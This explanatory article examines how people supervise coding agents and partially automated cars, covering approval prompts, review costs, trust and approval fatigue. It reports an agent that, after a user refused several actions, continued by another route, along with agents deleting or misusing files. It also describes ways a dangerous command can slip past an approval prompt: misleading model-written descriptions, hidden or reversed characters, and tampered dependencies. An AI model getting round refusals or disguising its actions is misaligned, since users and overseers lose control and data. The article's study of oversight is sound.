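# How closely people supervise autonomous agents in coding and driving

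## What it means to supervise an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal set by a person, choosing and taking the actions itself, such as turning a steering wheel or changing a program. Supervising an agent means checking some part of what it does and stepping in when something is wrong. The supervisor can check every step, some of the steps, or only the finished result. Each check uses some of the time saved by handing over the work, but errors in unchecked steps can go unnoticed.

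Coding and driving offer the best evidence on how people make this choice. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools that let it read, write and run software to complete a task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) counts software as an agent if it plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes a program that only completes the line a programmer is typing. A driver-assistance system has the narrower goal of keeping the car in its lane at a set speed without hitting the car in front.

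### A bug fix, from request to merged code

Suppose a web shop's staff notice that when they export an order as a spreadsheet, the last item is always missing. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the export and add a test. The work might then go like this, with a chance for a person to check at each stage.

1. The project already contains a file of standing instructions for the agent, along with settings that determine what it may do without asking. The developer can review or tighten both before making the request.
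2. The agent searches the code, finds a line that cuts the final row off every export, and proposes to delete it. The developer can read this plan and object before any code changes.
3. The agent deletes the line and writes a test. Each thing an agent does in the world, such as editing a file or running a command, is an action. Before an action the software may show a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow or refuse it. Under a setting called auto-approve, the action runs without a prompt.
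4. To try out the fix, the agent runs a command that wipes and rebuilds a test database. This too may trigger a prompt. A developer who is watching can also stop or redirect the agent at any moment, which is an interruption.
5. The agent returns a summary and a "diff", the list of lines it added and removed. The developer can read the diff, try the export by hand, or send the work back.
6. The developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. A colleague can review it before someone merges it, which makes the change part of the product.

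Two things could go wrong here. The line that cut off the last row may have had a purpose. Perhaps older orders end with a row of totals, and the export now lists the total as an item. The agent's new test would still pass because it checks only for the reported problem. The other risk is that the database command points at the shop's real customer records instead of the test copy and erases them.

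*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking an agent's code from checking its actions. A command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code the agent hands over. A careful reader of the diff has a fair chance of spotting a fault in the code but no chance of spotting an action of this kind.

### A motorway drive under partial automation

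A partial automation system steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes Ford's version, BlueCruise, in detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two collisions in 2024.

The driver first sets a cruising speed and can turn on an option that adjusts it to the posted limit. Hands-free mode works only on certain motorways for which the car has detailed maps. It switches on if lane markings are visible on both sides, the car is in the middle of its lane, and the driver is looking ahead and turning the wheel slightly by hand. The driver can then let go of the wheel. The car keeps to its lane, holds its speed, slows behind slower traffic and brakes for some obstacles, while a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking.

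The person still does the rest of the driving, including spotting hazards and noticing when the automation has failed. Some of those failures result from design decisions. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the 2022 cars that the NTSB examined does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford judged that braking suddenly for no reason would endanger surrounding traffic. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the separate emergency braking system to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to react at high speed in the dark. The driver therefore has to spot a broken-down car in the lane at night. The owner's manual does not specify the 65 mph restriction.

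A coding agent can wait an hour for permission with no loss except time, but a car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second and cannot pause for an answer. Reviewing the drive afterwards is of little use, because any crash has already happened. The driver therefore has to check what the car is doing continuously, and quickly enough to act.

SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions US regulators have adopted, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For a supervisor, what separates the middle levels is who must watch the road:

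- At Level 2, which is partial automation, the driver watches all the time.
- At Level 3 the car watches, within the conditions its maker specifies, such as slow traffic on a mapped motorway. The driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it.
- At Level 4 the car watches and also copes with its own failures, for example by pulling over. Within its permitted area or conditions, nobody on board has to be ready to drive.

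BlueCruise is a Level 2 system even in hands-free mode, so the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed software developers and distinguished four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning jointly, watching during the work, and reviewing it afterwards.

Setting limits in advance, which they call a priori control, covers everything a person configures before handing over a task. A developer can list files that the agent must never delete, ban a code library, describe the project in a standing instruction file, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do little harm. In the shop example, a rule blocking all access to the live database would have saved the customer records, even with nobody watching. It would not have protected the totals row, because the agent must be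 allowed to make changes such as deleting a line of export code. Limits guard against the kinds of harm that someone foresaw. Technical blocks apply regardless of what the model produces, so they are more reliable than written instructions, which work only if the model follows them.

In joint planning, or co-planning, the developer and the agent agree on what to build and how before the agent builds it. They may draft a plan together or break a large task into pieces that the developer can test separately, and sometimes the developer writes the few most important lines of code as a guide. Catching a misunderstanding takes the least effort at this stage. A developer who remembers the totals row can reject the proposed fix in one sentence, but if nobody thinks of it, the plan will leave it out. Even when the plan is good, the agent may depart from it or carry it out badly.

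Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions as they happen and pausing or stopping it when needed. Permission prompts are also a form of monitoring, although the software starts the exchange. Monitoring can catch an agent that is going in circles or has strayed from the task, and it is the last chance to stop a destructive command that no limit blocks. It is weak against errors that look reasonable one step at a time. For example, the edit that broke the older exports would look sensible in a log. Many agents also display a running account of their reasoning, but Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that this account can differ from what the agent does, so reading it is a poor substitute for looking at the actions.

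Post hoc review takes place after the agent has finished. The developer reads the diff, runs tests, tries the feature, and corrects the work or returns it. The whole result is available only at this stage, so review can reveal faults that no single step showed, such as two changes that conflict. But it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, and a reviewer who looks only at the code will miss whatever happened outside it. Tests help only as far as they cover the right cases, and in the shop example the agent wrote a test for the one case it knew about.

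During a drive, supervising an autonomous car depends almost entirely on watching it. The driver and the manufacturer can set limits beforehand, such as a maximum speed or a list of permitted roads, and the driver can choose the route. Reviewing a crash afterward may improve the next version of the system.

### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for the division of labour between people and machines. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At higher levels, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it acts without regard to the person.

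Feng and colleagues adapted the idea to AI agents in 2025, with five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and answers when it needs expertise or a preference. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. An observer can watch the agent and stop it, but the agent never waits for them to make a decision.

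These scales give people a common vocabulary, but they are harder to apply to a real working session. One developer may discuss the plan as a collaborator, let every file edit through as an observer, and insist on approving each command, and no single level describes all three. When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles in a draft questionnaire, test participants found the options slow and hard to interpret, so the final version used a plain five-point scale from close human supervision to independent work.

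### How long the delegated tasks have become

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could two years ago, and that changes what their supervisors have to check. The standard measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

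To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

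In March 2025 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

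METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these figures measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it would take a human expert, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours, leaving its supervisor with a working week of expert output after a single day.

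At a model's 50% time horizon, half of attempts fail, and the failures are unevenly spread across tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who hands over a task of that length cannot tell from the average which kind it is.

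There are two reasons for caution about the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because difficulty rose steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes. The human completion times are also less reliable than they look, because most of those for the new tasks are estimates, according to Faisal.

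METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and for the time-horizon measurements a program can usually score the answer. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, staff judged none of the designs good enough. No program could have made that judgement, so a person had to review every design.

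## When a check is worth its cost

It is often not worth reviewing everything an agent does, since it may take hundreds of actions on a task and most of them do no harm. A check on one action is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of real errors that the check detects
- *L* is the loss avoided by catching an error now instead of later
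- *c* is the cost of checking.

The rule comes from comparing the average cost with and without a check. Suppose an error costs *A* to fix immediately and *B* to fix later. Without a check, the average cost is *pB*. With a check, the supervisor always incurs *c*, the share *d* of errors that the check catches cost *A* each, and the rest still cost *B*. The check therefore saves *pd*(*B* − *A*) on average before subtracting *c*, and *L* is the difference *B* − *A*.

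Suppose 2% of a coding agent's commands are wrong, and a developer who spends 20 seconds (0.33 minutes) reading each command catches 70% of the bad ones. If a bad command takes 10 minutes to undo, reading each command saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.14 minutes, less than the 0.33 minutes spent. If it takes 40 hours to undo, as wiping the web shop's real customer records might, reading saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 2,400 = 33.6 minutes, about a hundred times the time spent.

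An estimate of how long checking takes should also include false alarms. If the developer wrongly flags 5% of good commands and spends three minutes on each before finding nothing wrong, the average check takes about nine seconds longer.

### Why reversibility can matter more than reliability

The table shows how many minutes the same 20-second check saves on average as the agent becomes more reliable.

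| Chance of error | Saving if an error costs 10 minutes | Saving if an error costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 33.6 |
| 0.2% | 0.014 | 3.36 |
| 0.02% | 0.0014 | 0.336 |

If a wrong command would take 40 hours to recover from, checking commands of that kind takes about as much time as it saves, even when only one in 5,000 is wrong. The agent would have to become a hundred times more reliable before the developer could stop reading those commands. A backup that cuts the recovery time to 10 minutes would let the developer stop immediately.

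Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Bounds and an undo function reduce *L*, while better visibility lowers *c* or raises *d*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises organisations that deploy agents to match human intervention to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity.

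Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter a task, has a separate category for effects that remain after someone restores the system. A backup can bring back deleted records, but it cannot unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. In driving, the loss *L* can be someone's life, which no backup can restore, although the chance of a serious failure in any given second is tiny.

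### How often to look

If every action in a batch has the same *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*, the supervisor should check either all of them or none. Checking only some makes sense when errors keep doing damage until someone notices. For example, an agent that has misread a request may keep building on its mistake, so the loss depends on when the supervisor last looked.

In 1970 Sheridan, who later co-wrote the ten-level scale of automation, worked out how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. In his analysis, the supervisor resets the controls at every look, using the best information available. To find the interval with the greatest overall benefit, the supervisor estimates in advance what a look might reveal and how much that would improve the settings.

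A simpler model shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent goes astray *r* times a minute on average, each minute astray wastes *k* minutes of work, and a look costs *c* minutes. If the supervisor looks every *T* minutes, an error runs for *T*/2 minutes on average before the next look. The total cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + *rkT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rk*).

If a check takes half a minute, the agent goes astray once every 200 minutes, and each minute astray wastes one minute, the best interval between checks is about 14 minutes. The best interval grows with the square root of the agent's reliability, so an agent that is four times as reliable still needs half as many checks. If each check catches only 70% of the errors present, the best interval drops to about 10 minutes, provided that the next check has the same 70% chance of catching an error the last one missed. For a car at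 motorway speed, the loss from each minute astray, *k*, is so large that the best interval is close to zero.

People do not closely follow the best schedule for checking. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to pay for a new reading. Their score combined the cost of the readings with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

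### Checking the plan, a milestone or the end result

Checking the plan has a high *L* and a low *c*, because a mistake in the plan can spoil every later step and a plan is quick to read. To find errors in carrying out the plan, the supervisor can check at milestones or wait for the finished result.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled this choice. They first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. When the result was wrong, people typically went back to the start and read through the steps until they found the first error, then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The model assigns a time to each of these stages and a chance of success to each step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

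In a simplified version of the model, a 20-step task has at most one error, which is equally likely at any step and spoils everything after it. The supervisor needs 15 seconds to inspect a step, and the agent needs 30 seconds to redo one. If the only check is at the end, finding and repairing an error takes 7.9 minutes on average. An extra check after step 10 cuts this to 4.1 minutes. If the extra check takes one minute, it saves time on average when the chance of an error in the task is above about 27%. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 33% chance of making at least one error in 20 steps, so the halfway check is worthwhile. At 99% per step, the chance is 18%, and checking only at the end is faster on average.

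Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks at the points the model chose reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Agents at the time often completed only 30% to 60% of tasks on standard tests, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks along the way. The model also measures only time, so it omits harm that redoing the work cannot repair.

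Errors that build on one another also change the all-or-nothing answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action as

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread, *β* is zero and the supervisor should review everything when *h* exceeds *c*, and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, each further unreviewed action adds more harm than the one before, and the best unreviewed share can lie in between:

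*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

In the worked examples, the supervisor should review about a fifth of the actions when the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and more than nine-tenths when the harm is 80% of that cost. The formula assumes that review catches every error and that all actions look alike. A supervisor who can tell risky actions, such as database commands, from safer ones, such as spelling corrections, should review the riskiest actions instead of choosing at random.

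### Estimating how often an agent is wrong

Supervisors rarely know *p* and have to estimate it, mostly from experience. Psychologists study such estimates as part of trust. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew did not step in. People who trust a system too little miss out on its benefits, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

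Knowing how reliable a system is on average is not enough, because *p* varies from one action to the next. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that matches particular functions and moments. A developer whose trust is specific might let an agent write tests unwatched but read all of its database commands. Systems with similar average accuracy can also need different amounts of review. In a comparison described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

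Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Knowing how it works can matter most in rare situations. A BlueCruise driver could complete hundreds of uneventful trips without learning that, at high speed, the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle.

A record without errors also gives only limited evidence of reliability. After *n* actions without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A hundred good commands in a row are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.02%, the point at which checking the 40-hour command is no longer worthwhile, would take about 15,000 good commands in a row. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements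 as agents demonstrate reliability. Users can quickly collect enough evidence to do this for easily reversed actions, but few will ever collect enough for the most damaging ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an agent's results on standard tests and updating the estimate after each success or failure, but they leave open how much weight the test results should get. The user's own count tends to be too low because it omits errors that nobody noticed. At a true error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 70%, a developer who checks every action finds errors in 1.4% of them. One who checks a tenth of the actions finds errors in only 0.14% of all actions, and may conclude that the agent hardly ever fails. Random spot checks can correct this if the developer divides the errors found by the number of actions checked. Spot checks can therefore be worth making even when *p* × *d* × *L* is less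 than *c*.

People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why people miss rare errors

The catch rate depends on the supervisor's attention, which is hard to sustain when there is little to find. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including watching for faults. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice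 when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge also argued that if designers use a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, even a perfectly attentive person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge therefore favoured automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and does little harm. Automatic shutdown suits many coding tasks but not a car in the fast lane.

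Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how a system's consistency affects the people monitoring it. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some people and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its failures than those whose system varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

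The people with the least to do performed well, so boredom alone does not explain this result. People who were busy with other tasks seem to have stopped watching a system once its behaviour became predictable. Paying less attention to a reliable system can be sensible, but it becomes complacency when a person checks less than the system's real error rate warrants. People whose only task was monitoring may not perform as well over a full working day, since each session was only as long as the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited.

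People's general attitude to automation is a poor predictor of how well they will monitor it. Lee and See describe another 1993 experiment, with automation whose reliability stayed constant, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

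If people watch less closely as errors become rarer, *d* falls along with *p*. For example, if an agent becomes ten times as reliable and its supervisor's catch rate drops from 70% to 35%, each check is worth a twentieth of what it was.

Too many checks can also lower the catch rate, sometimes by enough to make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a safety filter that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers 500. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent attempts one dangerous action a day. The first filter refers it 80% of the time, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions referred, so together they stop 72%. The second filter always refers it, but if its tired reviewer catches only 30%, together they stop only 30%.

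Better displays do not automatically raise the catch rate. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people more confident and helped them find errors faster, which lowered *c*. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so *d* did not rise.

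The choice of check may matter more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In the web shop, running all the existing tests would be a generic check, while exporting an old order that ends in a row of totals would expose the error.

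### How much autonomy developers would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. They used 1,535 written answers from 448 developers to infer the highest level of autonomy each developer would accept for the tasks they mentioned. In 74% of the answers, the developer would at most let AI produce work that takes effect only after approval. In 10%, the AI could act unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement.

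Developers with more experience of AI tools or a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Years of software experience and enthusiasm for technology made no detectable difference. The cost-of-checking rule doesn't account for risk tolerance. It treats a 1.4% chance of losing 40 hours as equal to a certain loss of 33.6 minutes. A cautious person would give up more than 33.6 minutes to avoid that risk, and so would check more often than someone following the rule.

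The type of work had a larger effect. The odds that developers would accept a higher level of autonomy were 67% higher for testing, code review and security than for ordinary development tasks. On the same comparison, the odds were 58% lower for design and planning, which developers saw as hard to reverse, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning.

Developers also accepted less autonomy on tasks that they enjoyed and identified with. A task's importance, its mental demands and the developer's sense of accountability did not predict the overall level of autonomy they accepted, but the last two mattered at particular points on the scale. Developers who felt more accountable were less likely to let AI produce the work instead of only advising. On mentally demanding tasks, developers were more likely to let AI proceed without their approval. The result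 for demanding tasks fits the rule, since checking takes more effort when a person's attention is already stretched. The result for enjoyment does not, because someone who likes writing code may want to keep doing it even if an agent would do it equally well.

Together, these traits and task features explained only 7% of the variation in the autonomy that developers would accept. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. Wu and colleagues also found that autonomy varied more between developers than between activities, so two people with the same agent and the same task may supervise it very differently. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed a single company with a pro-AI culture and recorded what developers would accept, which may differ from what they do at work.

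### Losses to other people and the value of understanding

A supervisor who counts only their own losses will check too little. Suppose that when the shop's records are wiped, the developer loses 15 minutes, and colleagues and customers lose the rest of the 40 hours. If the developer counts only those 15 minutes, a check saves an average of 0.21 minutes, so skipping it looks reasonable. If the developer counts everyone's losses, a check still saves an average of 33.6 minutes. Similarly, a driver who stops watching the road gets all the benefit, while people in other cars share the danger.

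Employers and regulators can narrow this gap by requiring certain checks or by holding supervisors responsible. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research showing that people reason more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision before its outcome is known, while people who answer for it only afterwards tend to defend the result. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend that developers answer for how they reviewed the work as well as for the finished product.

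A check that finds no error can still be useful because the supervisor learns about the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents erodes the skills and understanding that supervision requires. Skipping a check today may therefore make later checks less likely to catch errors. A developer who has followed the shop's export code for months might remember the row of totals, while one who has read only the agent's summaries probably would not. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it is uncertain how large the effect is for people who supervise agents.

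Bainbridge saw the same problem in industrial plants, where operators who rarely controlled the process lost the skill to take over in an emergency. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Choudhuri and colleagues similarly propose that software teams keep some entry-level tasks as practice for junior developers, even when an agent could do them.

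## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

The most direct way to supervise a coding agent is to approve each action before it happens. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers this as "Manual mode", which used to be the default. Most interactive sessions now start in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions instead, so users who want to approve actions themselves have to select Manual mode.

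### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search text, usually run without one. Products differ in which actions need approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Three showed a prompt before using their built-in tools to change a project file, and the other three made the change without asking.

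Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user has four options:

- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves a permanent rule for the project. The asterisk stands for any text, so later commands that begin with `npm test` run without a prompt.
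- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs the command and leaves later approvals to the second model.
- "No" refuses. If the user adds a reason, the agent carries on with that in mind. Otherwise it usually stops and waits.

A permanent rule can cover far more than the command that prompted it. Users can also write rules by hand. A rule for `git log *` allows only commands that display a project's history, while one for `git *` also allows commands that overwrite that history. Some programs run other programs, so a broad rule for one of them permits almost anything, including deleting the whole project.

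Refusals can be unclear too. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may also want to stop it from getting the password some other way.

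### What a prompt leaves out

A command's effects often depend on things the approval prompt does not show. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a working program. If the project relies on outside code that an attacker has tampered with, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings, but the user sees only a request to build the project. In the web shop, the command that rebuilds the test database could look the same even if a settings file pointed it at the real customer records.

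Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report serious accidents than trivial ones, so this figure does not show how often agents cause lasting damage.

The description can also mislead, because the model that chose the command also writes the description. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that carries out a model's actions, warns that a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command. Hidden characters, or characters that reverse the direction of the text, can make the displayed command look different from the one that will run.

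Approval prompts give users the least information about the actions they most need to check beforehand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval methods and finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command. Some show only the question "Allow this action?" Diffs typically accompany file edits, which users could inspect afterwards anyway.

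### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

People who see many permission prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

An acceptance rate near 100% is not enough to tell whether users are careful or careless. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if only 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of them.

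An overall approval rate gives little information about which actions people approve. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people had to allow or refuse each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, or 73% overall.

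If only 1% of the requests had gone beyond the task, people approving at the same rates would have accepted about 94% of all requests, which is close to Anthropic's first figure. They would still have allowed four in ten of the unrequested actions. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, since most of the group allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome. Excluding that call, they allowed 32% of the unrequested actions.

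Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, according to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's data. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Users may instead reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to run some tests.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This extra scrutiny helps only if they can recognise the risky requests, which is difficult when a prompt shows only the command.

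Besides fatigue, deadlines can lead people to approve requests without much thought. One interviewee often did so because they were rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn people who build permission software not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference.

### How people get used to warnings

Research on computer security warnings suggests how attention fades through habituation, a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory in which the brain forms a model of a warning when the person first sees it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen, without deciding to ignore the warning.

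Vance and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over a five-day working week. People paid less attention to warnings as they were repeated, and their attention recovered only partly overnight. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) is another brain-imaging study of how responses weaken with repetition.

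A second experiment by Vance and colleagues tested whether people also become less likely to act on warnings. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording through the microphone at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

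At first the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%. Everyone had passed the quiz, so ignorance of the rules probably didn't cause the decline. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, while a coding agent in Manual mode can produce that many prompts in a few minutes. About a third of the students' warnings were for forbidden apps, so they also had more reason to stay alert than someone whose prompts are nearly all harmless.

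*The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that when people get used to ordinary notifications, they also respond less to security warnings. This can happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Giving warnings a different look, or requiring a different kind of response, reduces the effect. A coding agent does neither if it uses the same box and "Yes" button for running tests and for deleting a database.

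Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to restore their attention, at least in the short run. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had handled the rest, and they allowed 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group, who set their own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts and allowed 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The study took about 11 minutes per person, so it could not show whether fewer prompts would help over weeks of use.

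### What developers report about their own approvals

Wu and colleagues asked developers how closely they review an agent's code and actions. They received 583 survey responses in August and September 2026 and kept 203. They first removed 122 responses, mostly because they were incomplete, were duplicates or failed attention checks. They then excluded 251 people who finished the survey in less than 13 minutes, when it was designed to take 20 to 30, and seven more after reading their answers. This strict screening may have removed some genuine responses. The results are also self-reported rather than recorded by software, so they depend on what developers remember doing.

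In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. Approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be reasonable, so these figures do not measure how often developers made mistakes.

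Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference is not statistically significant, but with only about 100 people in each group, the survey cannot rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

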